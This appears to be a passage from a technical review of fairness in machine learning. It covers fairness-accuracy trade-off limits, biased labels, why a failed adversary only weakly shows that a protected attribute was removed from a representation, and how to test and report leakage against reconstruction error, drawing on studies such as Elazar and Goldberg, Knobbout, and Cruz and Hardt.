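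To estimate the limits, Dehdashtian and colleagues trained a neural network whose last layer has an exact solution for each λ. They measured dependence with a kernel measure similar to HSIC. They tested the network on two sets of face photographs and on census data from Washington State. The table gives their results for FairFace, where the task is to predict sex and S is race, divided into seven groups. ARL uses an adversary, FairHSIC penalizes HSIC, and OptNet-ARL replaces the adversary with a kernel-based measure.

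| | Accuracy, trained for parity | Parity gap | Accuracy, trained for equal opportunity | Equal-opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARL | 92.5% | 6.1 | 93.4% | 1.3 |
| FairHSIC | 91.4% | 5.9 | 91.0% | 1.3 |
| OptNet-ARL | 93.3% | 5.8 | 92.9% | 1.7 |
| Estimated data-space limit | 94.4% | 3.1 | 96.2% | 0.3 |
| Estimated label-space limit | 100% | 3.1 | 100% | 0 |

All three methods were less accurate and less fair than the estimated data-space limit. Dehdashtian and colleagues found that a model could become fairer on FairFace without losing accuracy, so the methods' shortfall was not caused by making them fairer. The data-space and label-space limits were further apart on the other datasets. For equal opportunity, the data-space limit was about 20 points of accuracy below the label-space limit when the fairness requirement was loose, and about 40 points below when it was strict.

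Dehdashtian and colleagues also tested more than 1,000 image models that other people had already trained. Most were far from the data-space limit. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the best models reached the limit only where unfairness was high, with parity gaps above 20 points. A few models beat the limit on FairFace, which the researchers attribute to extra training data. The estimated limit may also have been too low, since they acknowledge that their method isn't guaranteed to find the true optimum. The estimates could also be too high, because they used all the available samples without a separate test set, and overfitting may have made the limits look better than a new sample would allow.

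Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, estimate a limit without training a fair model at all. They need only each person's group and the probability that the person's Y is 1. The most accurate classifier with a given parity gap predicts Y = 1 when this probability exceeds a threshold that differs by group:

1/2 + λ / (2π₁) for one group, and 1/2 − λ / (2π₂) for the other

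Here π₁ and π₂ are the groups' shares of the population, and a larger λ closes more of the gap. With λ at 0.1 and the Adult group sizes, the threshold is 57 percent for men and 35 percent for women. It moves further for women because they are the smaller group, so each changed decision shifts their approval rate by more. Averaging the errors at these thresholds gives one point on the trade-off curve, and varying λ gives the other points.

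On Adult and two other datasets, three existing methods for fair classification had higher errors than this estimated limit at every level of fairness. Some exceeded it even without a fairness requirement, which Sharma and colleagues suggest may be due to overfitting. A fourth method, MIFPO, usually had errors below the limit for parity, and they explain that it computes a different lower bound. The Adult limit is less certain than the others because its probabilities came from a logistic regression, and a better model might predict income more accurately.

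This limit is for a classifier that knows each person's group, so censoring can cost more than the curve indicates.

### When the recorded outcomes are wrong

All these limits assume that the recorded Y is correct. Suppose half of the women and half of the men in a company do their job well, but managers gave bad ratings to one in five of the women who did. The recorded base rates are then 50 percent for men and 40 percent for women. A classifier that correctly identifies every good worker selects half of each group, so it satisfies parity. Measured against the ratings, it is always right about men and wrong about 10 percent of women. The error rates for the two groups add up to 10 percentage points, the minimum that the base-rate bound allows, but in every case counted as an error, the rating is wrong and the classifier is right.

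Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, argue that many reported accuracy losses from fairness are of this kind. Because nobody has the true labels for real data, they used simulations where they knew the truth and added the bias themselves. In one test they took records from COMPAS, treated two-year reoffending as the truth, and sampled the test data so that reoffending was equally common in both groups. They then corrupted the labels to disadvantage one group and trained classifiers on the corrupted labels. Fairer classifiers were less accurate when scored against the corrupted labels but more accurate when scored against the original ones, and this advantage grew with the amount of bias. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) similarly reports that, on synthetic data, a fair model did worse than an unfair one on a biased proxy but about equally well on the true outcome.

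The argument depends on what Wick and colleagues call the "we're all equal" assumption, that the true labels are independent of S. Zhao and colleagues showed that no accuracy need be lost under this same condition, so much of the simulations' result is built into their setup. Wick and colleagues acknowledge the risk of circularity but reply that the result was still not guaranteed, because a classifier that guesses at random is also fair. When they kept the real difference between the groups in the COMPAS data, enforcing parity reduced accuracy at first and improved it only once the added label bias was large.

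In the reviews that the machine learning conference NeurIPS published (2019), the reviewers of *Unlocking Fairness* disagreed about how new its point was. One suspected that the paper was attacking a straw man, since many papers already say that their accuracy figures come from biased labels. After the rebuttal, this reviewer conceded that confusion about label bias might be more common than it had seemed, and raised the paper's score. Another reviewer objected that the proposed training method relies on unlabelled data assumed to be fair.

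Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, assume that the features are biased and the labels are correct. In their example, exam scores are normally distributed with a variance of 1. Qualified people average 4 in both groups, while unqualified people average 0 in the privileged group and 1 in the disadvantaged group. The exam therefore separates qualified from unqualified people less well in the disadvantaged group. If half of each group is qualified, the most accurate pass marks are 2 for the privileged group and 2.5 for the disadvantaged group. At these marks, 2.3 percent of qualified people in the privileged group wrongly fail, compared with 6.7 percent in the disadvantaged group.

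Equal opportunity requires these two percentages to match. Lowering the disadvantaged group's pass mark to 2 achieves that, but more unqualified people pass, and the group's total error rises from 6.7 to 9.1 percent. Dutta and colleagues prove that there is always an "ideal" distribution of scores for which the fair rule is also the most accurate. In this example, unqualified people in both groups average 0 under the ideal distribution.

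An employer who uses the existing exam still makes more mistakes, because the labels in the example are correct. The theorem guarantees only that some ideal distribution exists. Many may fit, and the proof doesn't identify any of them as a fair version of the actual world. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) takes a causal approach to the same problem and adjusts the data towards a hypothetical fair world before training. Accuracy in such a world depends on how researchers define it, so people who disagree about which differences are unfair will still disagree about how much accuracy is lost.

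The dispute has practical consequences in criminal justice. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, trained models on COMPAS data with and without a parity constraint. The constraint reduced accuracy, measured against the outcome in the dataset, by 30.9 percent for Black defendants and 4.5 percent for everyone else. They argue that these figures overstate the loss because the models learn to predict rearrest, which reflects where and whom the police arrest as well as who commits crimes. Critics of fairness constraints often accept that arrest data are biased, but reply that meeting common definitions of fairness still means releasing some people who will commit further crimes.

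To answer them, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai used follow-up records covering two years after release. With the constraint, the number of reoffenders the model had rated low-risk fell from 63 to 2 among Black defendants and from 27 to 1 among others. That fall is weak evidence by itself, because a model can also miss fewer reoffenders by rating more people high-risk. The follow-up records have the original problem too, since, as Cofone and Khern-am-nuai note, reliable data exist only on who is arrested, not who commits crimes.

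Wick and colleagues also simulated biased sampling, in which the training data contained too few positive examples from the protected group. Two standard methods enforced parity on this skewed sample and overcompensated, so their predictions on new data were unfair to the other group and less accurate. A method that enforced parity on a large unlabelled sample without the skew avoided both problems.

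When hiding the variable does lower accuracy, better data can reduce the loss. Dutta and colleagues prove that an additional feature makes a group's qualified and unqualified members easier to separate if and only if it provides information about Y that the existing features do not. In their exam example, they add a second test on which the disadvantaged group's qualified members average one point more than its unqualified members. The group's error under equal opportunity then falls from 9.1 to 7.3 percent. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, cites work on several other prediction tasks in which researchers improved both accuracy and fairness, either by collecting more data or by correcting for bias in the data they had.

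## What does an adversary's accuracy show about leakage?

Reconstruction error and accuracy on later tasks measure how much useful information censoring removes. To measure how well censoring hides the protected variable, S, most papers report how accurately an adversary predicts S from the representation, Z. Z can still leak S when this accuracy is near the majority-class rate. Even the best possible adversary can score near that rate when Z reveals a lot about S, and a weak adversary can miss a leak that a better one would find.

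### Ninety percent accuracy with a large leak

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and 100 of them have a disability, which is the protected variable. An encoder reduces each application to one of two codes:

| | Disability (S = 1) | No disability (S = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code A | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Code B | 20 | 780 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Forty percent of the applicants with code A have a disability, compared with 2.5 percent of those with code B. Most applicants with either code have no disability, so an adversary who sees the code is most accurate when guessing "no disability" for everyone. That guess is right 90 percent of the time, which is the majority-class rate, so the code does not improve the adversary's accuracy.

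The code still reveals a lot about disability. The uncertainty about whether an applicant is disabled is 0.47 bits without the code. Knowing the code changes it to 0.97 bits for the 200 applicants with code A and 0.17 bits for the other 800, an average of 0.33 bits. The leakage is therefore 0.14 bits, about 30 percent of the maximum. A lender who rejects everyone with code A turns down 80 percent of the disabled applicants and 13 percent of the others, a parity gap of 67 percentage points.

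*Balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracies within the two groups, detects this leak. Giving the same answer for everyone always scores 50 percent, however unequal the groups are in size. An adversary that guesses "disability" for code A and "no disability" for code B correctly classifies 80 percent of the disabled applicants and 87 percent of the others, for a balanced accuracy of 83 percent. Its ordinary accuracy is 86 percent, four points lower than guessing "no disability" every time, so an adversary that maximizes ordinary accuracy would never make these guesses.

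A researcher can find the leak with the same adversary. An adversary that minimizes log-loss would correctly give a disability probability of 40 percent for code A and 2.5 percent for code B. The information disappears only when the researcher turns these probabilities into guesses with a cut-off of 50 percent, because both are below it. A cut-off of 10 percent, the share of disabled people among all applicants, gives the highest balanced accuracy. The leak also shows in the log-loss, which falls from 0.47 bits to 0.33.

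Many papers report the *AUROC*, which needs no cut-off. It is the probability that the adversary gives a higher score to a randomly chosen member of one group than to a randomly chosen member of the other, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In this example the AUROC equals the balanced accuracy, 0.83, because there are only two codes.

### From balanced accuracy to the parity gap

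The same classifier can serve as a guess about S or as a decision about a loan, and this links balanced accuracy to the parity gap. Suppose it outputs 1 for a share t₁ of the group with S = 1 and a share t₀ of the other group. As a guess about S, its balanced accuracy is

(t₁ + 1 − t₀) / 2

As a decision, its parity gap is the difference between t₁ and t₀. If t₁ is the larger, then

parity gap = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

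With the two codes, this is 2 × 0.833 − 1 = 0.67. A balanced accuracy below 50 percent does not indicate extra secrecy, because anyone can reverse the guesses and turn 43 percent into 57 percent.

Edwards and Storkey use this link to justify training against an adversary. They consider a set of classifiers, H, that contains the reverse of each of its members. The *H-divergence* between two groups is twice the largest parity gap that any classifier in H produces. If the lender's own classifier belongs to H, its gap cannot exceed the largest one, so

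parity gap ≤ ½ × H-divergence = 2 × (best balanced accuracy in H) − 1

For example, if the best adversary in H has a balanced accuracy of 55 percent, no decision rule in H can have a parity gap above 10 points. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) attributes a similar result to McNamara and colleagues and to an earlier paper. That result bounds a decision rule's disparate impact in terms of the rule's error in predicting S.

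The limit applies only to classifiers in H. If the adversary is a logistic regression and the lender uses a decision tree, the adversary's failure to recover S does not guarantee that the lender will fail too. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* warns that later users may recover S if their models are more powerful than those used to censor the data, which is a problem for regulators who have to certify the result.

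The limit also depends on the best classifier in H, but a researcher has only the one that training found. The measured limit also holds only for the people in the sample. Edwards and Storkey quote a theorem on how far it can be from the limit for everyone, with a margin of error that grows with the flexibility of H and shrinks with the size of the sample. For linear classifiers on a representation of 100 numbers, with 10,000 people in each group, the formula they print allows the true limit to be up to about 16 points above the measured one, at 95 percent confidence.

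The limit describes the worst decision rule, so the decisions people actually make may be much fairer. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, trained networks to detect edema, a build-up of fluid, on chest X-rays while an adversary tried to infer the patient's sex. The networks' rates of positive predictions for women and men differed by about 7 points. But new classifiers predicted sex from the same representations with an AUROC of 0.95. At that AUROC, some cut-off on the classifier's score must produce a parity gap of at least 68 points. A small gap in one network's predictions is therefore weak evidence about how large a gap another user could produce from its representation.

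### A fresh classifier after training

The accuracy of the adversary trained alongside the encoder is the easiest to report, since the training program has already computed it. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed that this number can be badly misleading. They trained networks on two tasks, predicting whether a tweet had contained a positive or a negative emoji and predicting whether it had mentioned another user. An adversary tried to infer the tweet writer's race, gender or age from the representation. Every dataset had equal numbers from both groups, so guessing would be right half the time.

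After the network for the emoji task had trained for 50 rounds, the adversary predicted race with 49.0 percent accuracy, which suggested that the encoder had hidden race completely. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its output. The new classifier had the same design and data as the adversary, but it predicted race with 56.0 percent accuracy. The table gives the results for all four combinations.

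| Task | Protected variable | Task accuracy, without and with adversary | New classifier's accuracy, without and with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | race | 67.4%, 64.7% | 64.5%, 56.0% |
| Mention | race | 81.2%, 81.5% | 71.5%, 63.1% |
| Mention | gender | 77.5%, 75.6% | 60.1%, 58.5% |
| Mention | age | 74.7%, 72.5% | 59.4%, 57.3% |

The training adversary's final accuracy was within four points of 50 percent in every case. For gender and age, censoring lowered the new classifier's accuracy by only about two points, so most of the original leak remained. The groups are equal in size, so accuracy equals balanced accuracy, and an accuracy of 63.1 percent means that a decision based on the representation could have a parity gap of 26 points.

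Moyer and colleagues had seen the same pattern in a different adversarial method. A likely reason is that the encoder keeps changing during training, so the adversary is always fitted to an earlier version of it. A new classifier can be trained for as long as necessary because the encoder is frozen.

Elazar and Goldberg also checked whether the encoder had only memorized how to censor its training tweets. If it had, a new classifier should have failed on those tweets, but it was right for 58 to 64 percent of them. They found that rare words accounted for part of the leak. Tweets for which the new classifiers consistently got the writer's race right contained rarer words than tweets on which the classifiers disagreed. Presumably the encoder had seen too few examples of those words to learn to censor them.

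Strengthening the adversary reduced leakage only somewhat. Elazar and Goldberg tried adversaries with up to 8,000 hidden units instead of 300, gave the adversary more weight, and trained against up to five at once. On the emoji task, five adversaries lowered the new classifier's accuracy on race from 56.0 to 54.8 percent, but two adversaries raised it to 57.4. For gender and age, the best settings left the classifier's accuracy at 54.1 and 53.2 percent. With the heaviest weight, the emoji network failed to learn its own task. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that nobody should trust the training adversary's score without checking it against a separately trained classifier, preferably on unseen data.

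Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, extended the test to photographs, health records and online reviews. They use "overlearning" to mean that a network learns attributes its task doesn't require. A network trained to recognise gender in photographs of faces also learned to distinguish races, even when all of its training photographs showed people of one race. An adversary can't censor an attribute that never varies in the training data, because the adversary must be trained on examples with different values of S. Where censoring was possible, it generally left some of the information or made the main task less accurate, and stronger censoring did not reliably help.

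Song and Shmatikov also recovered much more information about the protected variable than an earlier paper had reported for the same kind of censoring. The earlier paper had tested its representations with logistic regression, a weaker classifier than the adversary used in training. Because the encoder had already learned to defeat the stronger classifier, such a test would almost certainly detect little leakage.

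### Does the recovered pattern apply to other people?

A new classifier's accuracy can also overstate leakage. In Elazar and Goldberg's data on gender and age, all the tweets came from 436 people. A classifier might learn that the men in this sample happen to tweet about a particular television series, which would reveal little about men elsewhere.

Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) tested this possibility in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*. They distinguish patterns that hold almost everywhere, such as the phrase "as a mother", from patterns that hold only in one kind of text and from coincidences in a finite sample. They trained the classifiers on the original tweets and tested them on other collections to find out which kind of pattern the classifiers had learned. The figures are percentages of correct guesses, and random guessing would again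 be right half the time.

| Test data | Age, no adversary | Age, with adversary | Gender, no adversary | Gender, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection, new authors | 67.9 | 53.5 | 56.8 | 53.7 |
| Tweets by 100 other people | – | – | 50.9 | 52.6 |
| Another collection of tweets | – | – | 51.6 | 50.7 |
| Blogs | 50.6 | 55.1 | 50.9 | 50.0 |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 49.3 |
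| Other social media | 50.3 | 50.2 | 50.3 | 48.3 |

Accuracy fell to nearly 50 percent on most of the other collections, even for the network trained without an adversary. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the patterns were specific to the original sample and would not bias the network's decisions about new people. They also found that 28 volunteers could not tell an author's gender from tweets that the classifiers had labelled correctly and with high confidence.

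This is a serious objection to the original results for gender and age, but it has limits. The reply does not discuss an exception in the table, where the age classifier with adversarial training did better on blogs, at 55.1 percent, than on new authors from the original collection. The reply also did not retest race. Elazar and Goldberg had already tested race on 166,000 unseen tweets and found a higher accuracy, 59.7 percent. Race was an unusually easy target, though, because the labels came partly from the words people used.

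Barrett and colleagues tested the blogs with classifiers they had trained on the original tweets. Near-random accuracy on the blogs shows that the old patterns did not transfer, but someone with labelled blogs could train a new classifier and might find other patterns. The reply therefore shows whether one known leak affects new people, but it does not establish that the representation is safe in each new setting. Barrett and colleagues accept that adversarial training does not always remove the protected variable.

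### Linear and nonlinear tests

Many papers on language models test for leakage with logistic regression, which is quick to train and has few settings. But it can completely miss information that a slightly more complex classifier would find.

Suppose Z consists of two columns, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a person is a woman if the two values match and a man if they differ. Neither column alone helps predict gender. The average record is (0, 0) for both groups, so by Belrose and colleagues' theorem, no logistic regression can do better than giving everyone a 50 percent probability of being a woman. But a decision tree that checks one column and then the other predicts gender correctly every time.

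The failure of logistic regression also does not rule out unfair linear decisions. A lender could add the two columns and approve only people whose sum is above 1. This linear rule approves half of the women and none of the men, a gap of 50 points. Logistic regression misses the rule because it minimizes log-loss, while the limit on the parity gap has to be calculated from the linear classifier with the highest balanced accuracy. That classifier guesses "woman" only when both values are +1 and is right 75 percent of the time.

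Parikh and colleagues found a less artificial case in their X-ray data. In three experiments, they computed random nonlinear features of the representation and applied LEACE to them. Linear tests then predicted sex at close to the chance level, but the best test of any kind reached an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.91. The face templates in *TEMPER* also looked safe when tested with logistic regression, but not when tested with the strongest attacker.

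### Information that a given user can extract

A theory by Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, makes the choice of test explicit. Their example is an encrypted message. It has high mutual information with the sender's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but for anyone else it is useless. They therefore define information relative to a *predictive family*, V, the set of predictors that a user is able to run:

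H_V(S | Z) = lowest average log-loss of any predictor in V that receives Z

I_V(Z → S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S | Z)

H_V(S) is the lowest log-loss without Z. The reduction in this loss when Z is available, I_V, is the *usable information* about S in Z. If V contains every possible predictor, I_V equals the mutual information. In the two-column example, I_V is zero bits for logistic regression and one bit for decision trees. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes more generally that a highly nonlinear encoding can hold a lot of information but little that a limited predictor can use.

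Processing Z cannot raise its mutual information with S, but it can raise the usable information, as decryption does. For example, multiplying the two columns together gives +1 for every woman and −1 for every man, so logistic regression on the product is right every time. Simple classifiers that fail on a censored file may therefore succeed once a recipient transforms it. Song and Shmatikov trained a network to make censored representations resemble uncensored ones, and this usually made the protected attribute easier to infer.

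A neural network can also hide information in very small differences between values. Suppose an encoder shifts every woman's value by one millionth and does not round its output. A classifier designed for values around 1 would probably not detect the shift, but a recipient could round each value to five decimal places, subtract the rounded value from the unrounded one and magnify the difference. If the unshifted values had no more than five decimals, this would separate the groups perfectly. Rounding inside the encoder would prevent this.

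Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, conclude that methods which use neither randomness nor rounding have serious trouble removing a protected attribute. They base this partly on theory and partly on a test with 225,000 trained models and 110,000 runs of automated machine learning, in which software searches through classifiers and settings by itself. They used the automated search to extract the protected attribute from representations that were supposed to be fair, and they warn that such representations can look fair at first glance.

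Seen this way, Edwards and Storkey's adversary lowers the usable information for one family of predictors. Xu and colleagues trained each encoder against one of several families of neural networks, then tested it with all of them. On three datasets common in fairness research, an encoder usually leaked least to the family it was trained against.

Usable information is easier to estimate from a sample when the family of predictors is limited. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that tightens as the family gets simpler and the sample grows. The bound is a worst case, and it is often too loose to certify a small leak. If no predictor assigns a probability below 1 percent, one term of the bound alone is 0.36 bits for 10,000 records, more than twice the 0.14 bits that leaked in the disability example. With a million records, that term falls to 0.04 bits.

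The right family of adversaries to test depends on who will receive the data. A bank that keeps Z in-house and uses only logistic regression could reasonably test only what linear rules can extract, provided it also checks the parity gaps of those rules directly. An owner who publishes Z can't control which models others use on it, so it needs to test the widest family it feasibly can.

### Why a failed adversary gives only a lower bound

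The lower bound on mutual information that adversarial training uses also applies to usable information. If V includes predictors that ignore Z and give everyone the same probability, whatever that probability is, then

H(S) − log-loss of the trained adversary ≤ I_V(Z → S) ≤ I(S; Z)

The first inequality holds because training may not find the best predictor in V, and the second because a predictor outside V may be better still. Both errors make the measured leakage too low. An adversary's success on new records is therefore evidence of a leak, apart from sampling error, but its failure only gives a lower limit of zero, which was already known before training.

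The same reasoning applies to the parity gap. A balanced accuracy of 60 percent shows that a gap of 20 points is possible, but a balanced accuracy of 50 percent does not rule out larger gaps. A few methods avoid this weakness by building encoders with a proven limit on the gap of any classifier. For all other methods, the evidence of secrecy is that the classifiers tested failed to predict the protected variable, and the strength of that evidence depends on how good those classifiers were.

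### What a sound test needs

The test should start only when the encoder is final. Researchers then train new classifiers on its output, using data from people who were not in the encoder's training set, and measure their accuracy on a third set. No person should appear in more than one set. Splitting tweets or X-rays at random can put one person's records in two sets, and a classifier could then recognise individuals. Barrett and colleagues kept authors separate when they built their new test set, and Parikh and colleagues put all of a patient's X-rays in the same set.

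Researchers should test several kinds of classifier. In their main experiments, Parikh and colleagues used logistic regression, a gradient-boosted tree (a sum of many small decision trees) and three neural networks, and reported the highest AUROC among them. Each classifier needs tuning, because an untuned neural network may fail to predict the protected variable even from a representation that leaks a lot of information about it. Cerrato and colleagues' automated search is one way to tune them. Researchers who pick the best of many classifiers should choose it using separate validation data or correct for the number of attempts, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high.

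Two control runs make a classifier's failure to recover S easier to interpret. One applies the same classifiers to the uncensored representation. If they cannot recover S there either, their failure on the censored version is little evidence that censoring removed it. The other shuffles the values of S among the people, which should bring accuracy down to chance. A higher accuracy would suggest a mistake in the test. Barrett and colleagues ran this control and got between 49.5 and 50.3 percent.

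A score near chance also needs a margin of error. Parikh and colleagues tested whether their networks' risk scores revealed sex among patients with the same diagnosis, and accepted a result only if the upper end of its confidence interval was at most 0.55. For edema, one network passed with an AUROC of 0.515 and an upper end of 0.540. For an enlarged heart, an AUROC of 0.514 failed because the upper end was 0.557. Enlarged hearts were rarer in the data, which probably explains the wider interval. A pass limits only how well these particular classifiers can predict sex for new patients from the same source.

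If the encoder adds random noise, the test should cover recipients who get several versions of a record. Parikh and colleagues tried three settings of a noisy encoder on the edema data. The AUROC stayed between 0.50 and 0.54 when the tests used one version of each X-ray. All three settings failed when the tests used the average output or several versions of the same X-ray, because averaging removes noise. An owner who releases a new noisy copy every month would therefore eventually reveal the protected variable.

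## How should the two numbers be reported together?

An encoder can achieve low adversary accuracy by destroying the data, or low reconstruction error by leaving S in place, so neither number is very informative alone. Papers combine them in several ways, and which method looks best can depend on the format. Knobbout's tests of dampening and stacking are a useful first case because they are small and include both numbers.

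### Censoring the digit 8 and the tone of a review

The first test uses MNIST, a set of 60,000 small images of handwritten digits. The protected variable, S, is 1 if the digit is an 8 and 0 otherwise. Knobbout chose this task for its difficulty rather than its practical use. Only about a tenth of the images are 8s, and it is often unclear how to disguise a digit while keeping the image intact.

The second test uses 25,000 film reviews from IMDb, each converted into 512 numbers by a language model. Someone sorting such reviews by topic would want groups about horror or musicals, but some groups contain only praise or only complaints. S is therefore whether the review is positive.

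Knobbout trained every model for 30 passes through the data. His own method used one encoder for 30 passes, two for 15 each, or three for 10 each. He compared it with Edwards and Storkey's older method of alternating training, with a weight of 1 on the adversary's loss and either logistic regression or a neural network as the adversary. The uncensored baseline was an ordinary autoencoder trained without an adversary. He then trained two new classifiers to predict S from each finished representation, using a separate part of the data, and repeated everything ten times. The table gives their average accuracy in percent, with the variation between runs.

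| Method | Digit 8, logistic regression | Digit 8, neural network | Sentiment, logistic regression | Sentiment, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncensored | 96 ± 0 | 99 ± 0 | 79 ± 1 | 81 ± 0 |
| Older method, logistic adversary | 92 ± 3 | 95 ± 1 | 62 ± 14 | 65 ± 13 |
| Older method, neural adversary | 93 ± 2 | 95 ± 1 | 68 ± 12 | 69 ± 12 |
| New method, one encoder | 91 ± 1 | 98 ± 1 | 58 ± 3 | 61 ± 4 |
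| New method, two encoders | 90 ± 0 | 95 ± 1 | 53 ± 2 | 54 ± 2 |
| New method, three encoders | 91 ± 0 | 93 ± 2 | 53 ± 3 | 53 ± 3 |
| Majority-class rate | 90 | 90 | 50 | 50 |

With three encoders, the neural network is right 93 percent of the time about 8s and 53 percent of the time about sentiment. These figures are hard to compare until we know the range each could have covered. One way to put them on a common scale is to calculate how much of the adversary's original advantage over guessing is left:

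(accuracy − majority-class rate) / (uncensored accuracy − majority-class rate)

This is like the dampening formula, with the uncensored accuracy in place of 100 percent. It gives 3/9 for 8s, so a third of the advantage remains, and 3/31 for sentiment, or about a tenth.

| Method | Advantage left, digit 8 | Advantage left, sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Older method, logistic adversary | 56% | 48% |
| Older method, neural adversary | 56% | 61% |
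| New method, one encoder | 89% | 35% |
| New method, two encoders | 56% | 13% |
| New method, three encoders | 33% | 10% |

The shares for 8s are imprecise because one point of accuracy equals 11 percent of the advantage. The two-point variation either side of 93 percent means the share could be anywhere from 11 to 56 percent.

The result also depends on the test classifier. Logistic regression scores 91 percent whether the new method uses one encoder or three, so its score doesn't show the improvement found with the neural network.

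Even the rescaled figure is consistent with a wide range of parity gaps, because 8s are rare. A classifier that is right 93 percent of the time might recognise 30 percent of the 8s and never mistake another digit for an 8, which is a gap of 30 points. Or it might recognise every 8 and wrongly flag 8 percent of the other digits, which is a gap of 92 points. If Knobbout had reported the number of right and wrong guesses for each group, readers could have calculated the gap.

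### What happened to reconstruction

Knobbout reports reconstruction error as curves over the 30 passes. For the first three to five passes, the curves for the new method and the uncensored autoencoder are almost identical, because the representation is still changing too fast for the adversary to learn much and dampening is therefore close to zero. The curves then separate, and the error jumps briefly whenever a new encoder with random parameters joins the stack. The new method's error often stays close to the uncensored autoencoder's, and he describes the new method as preserving the data much better than the older one.

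In two sample images, the new method with three encoders turned an 8 into a 3 in one and a 6 in the other. The older method left a faint 8 on most digits, including digits that were not 8s. In the film reviews, censoring removed the groups described by "worst, waste, bad" and "great, recommend, excellent", although "waste" was still among the top words of one group.

Stacking more encoders lowered leakage but raised reconstruction error. Stacking may not be the only cause, because each encoder also got fewer training passes in the versions with more encoders.

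Knobbout concludes that his method beats the older one at both censoring and reconstruction. The accuracy table supports this for two or three encoders on the reviews and for three on the digits. But with one encoder, the new method leaks more about 8s than the older one.

Some of the evidence for the conclusion is missing. Knobbout gives no reconstruction errors for new records because, he says, they equal the final training errors. That is plausible with this much data, but readers cannot check it. He also says he tried other weights for the older method, and that it did worse on both measures except where it learned a plain copy or a constant. He reports results only for a weight of 1, so readers cannot see how close the other settings came. His main proposal is a cap on the adversary's score, but these experiments stop after a fixed number of encoders instead of using the cap.

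The older method's results on the reviews varied by 12 to 14 points between runs, which makes the average hard to interpret. Suppose half the runs produced a copy, with 80 percent accuracy and no error, and half produced a constant, with 50 percent accuracy and a large error. The averages would be 65 percent and a moderate error, a compromise that no run achieved. Plotting both numbers for each run would reveal such a split.

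### One point or a whole curve

Suppose that half the people in a dataset have S = 1. Method A leaves an adversary accuracy of 0.55 and a reconstruction error of 0.30, while method B leaves 0.65 and 0.20. A hides S better and B keeps more of the data, so we can't tell from these numbers which method is better. The two pairs could even come from two settings of the same method. If a researcher retrains B with more weight on the adversary and gets an adversary accuracy of 0.55 with an error of 0.27, B is better at that level of leakage.

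A trade-off curve provides these extra points. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) remove S from language-model embeddings in many small rounds. After each round, they measure leakage and accuracy on a later task. They define leakage as the highest accuracy among several nonlinear adversaries. Their plots start at the majority-class rate, so the distance from the origin shows the adversary's remaining advantage. They base each curve on five independent runs. The same format works with reconstruction error in place of task accuracy.

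A curve is most useful when it shows only the *Pareto frontier*, the settings that no other setting of the method beats on both numbers. Researchers should select these settings on validation data and plot their results on test data.

A new method should also be compared with random mixtures of existing methods. Suppose an owner encodes a random half of the records with A and the rest with B, and marks each record with the method used. The adversary accuracy is then 0.60 and the error is 0.25. If a new method C has an adversary accuracy of 0.60 and an error of 0.26, neither A nor B beats it on both numbers, but the mixture has the same leakage and less error, so C adds nothing useful.

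### Comparing at the same leakage

With curves for two methods, a reader can choose a level of leakage and compare the errors at that level. In Knobbout's results for the digit 8, the two-encoder version and both older versions happen to leave the neural network at 95 percent, so their reconstruction errors can be compared directly, at least for that classifier.

Kenfack and colleagues' main results show why matching is needed. They plotted accuracy and fairness for five weights on the adversary. Stacking gave smaller gaps between groups but slightly lower accuracy. An ordinary adversarial encoder might produce the same trade-off if its adversary had more weight. To establish that stacking itself helps, they would need to show that it gives higher accuracy at the same gap.

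Two methods can't be compared at the same adversary accuracy if only one of them reaches it. On three datasets with embeddings fine-tuned for the later task, Akbari and colleagues found that the best older method still left the adversary 12 to 14 points above the majority-class rate. Their own method brought the adversary down to roughly the majority-class rate, so there was no older result to compare it with at that level.

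Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, studied how much unmatched comparisons had distorted research on fair classification. In 2016, Hardt and two colleagues had proposed a simple method called post-processing, which leaves a trained model alone and chooses a separate cut-off on its score for each group. Hundreds of papers then claimed to improve on it. Cruz and Hardt identify two common errors in those comparisons:

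- Post-processing usually had to make the groups' error rates exactly equal, while its competitors only had to make them roughly equal.
- The competing methods often started from different underlying models, so a better result could come from a better model and have nothing to do with fairness.

To correct the second error, they take a model trained to be fair and choose new cut-offs for each group purely to maximise accuracy. This step, which they call *unprocessing*, shows how accurate the underlying model could have been without any fairness requirement, so researchers can compare it with other unconstrained models.

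Cruz and Hardt trained 1,000 models on each of five US census datasets, with 50 random settings for each of 20 combinations of methods. On every dataset, they post-processed only the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing. At every level of fairness, the post-processed model matched or beat all 1,000 models. Some fairness methods had seemed to improve accuracy over ordinary models, possibly because they use more computing time, and one of them took about ten times as long to train.

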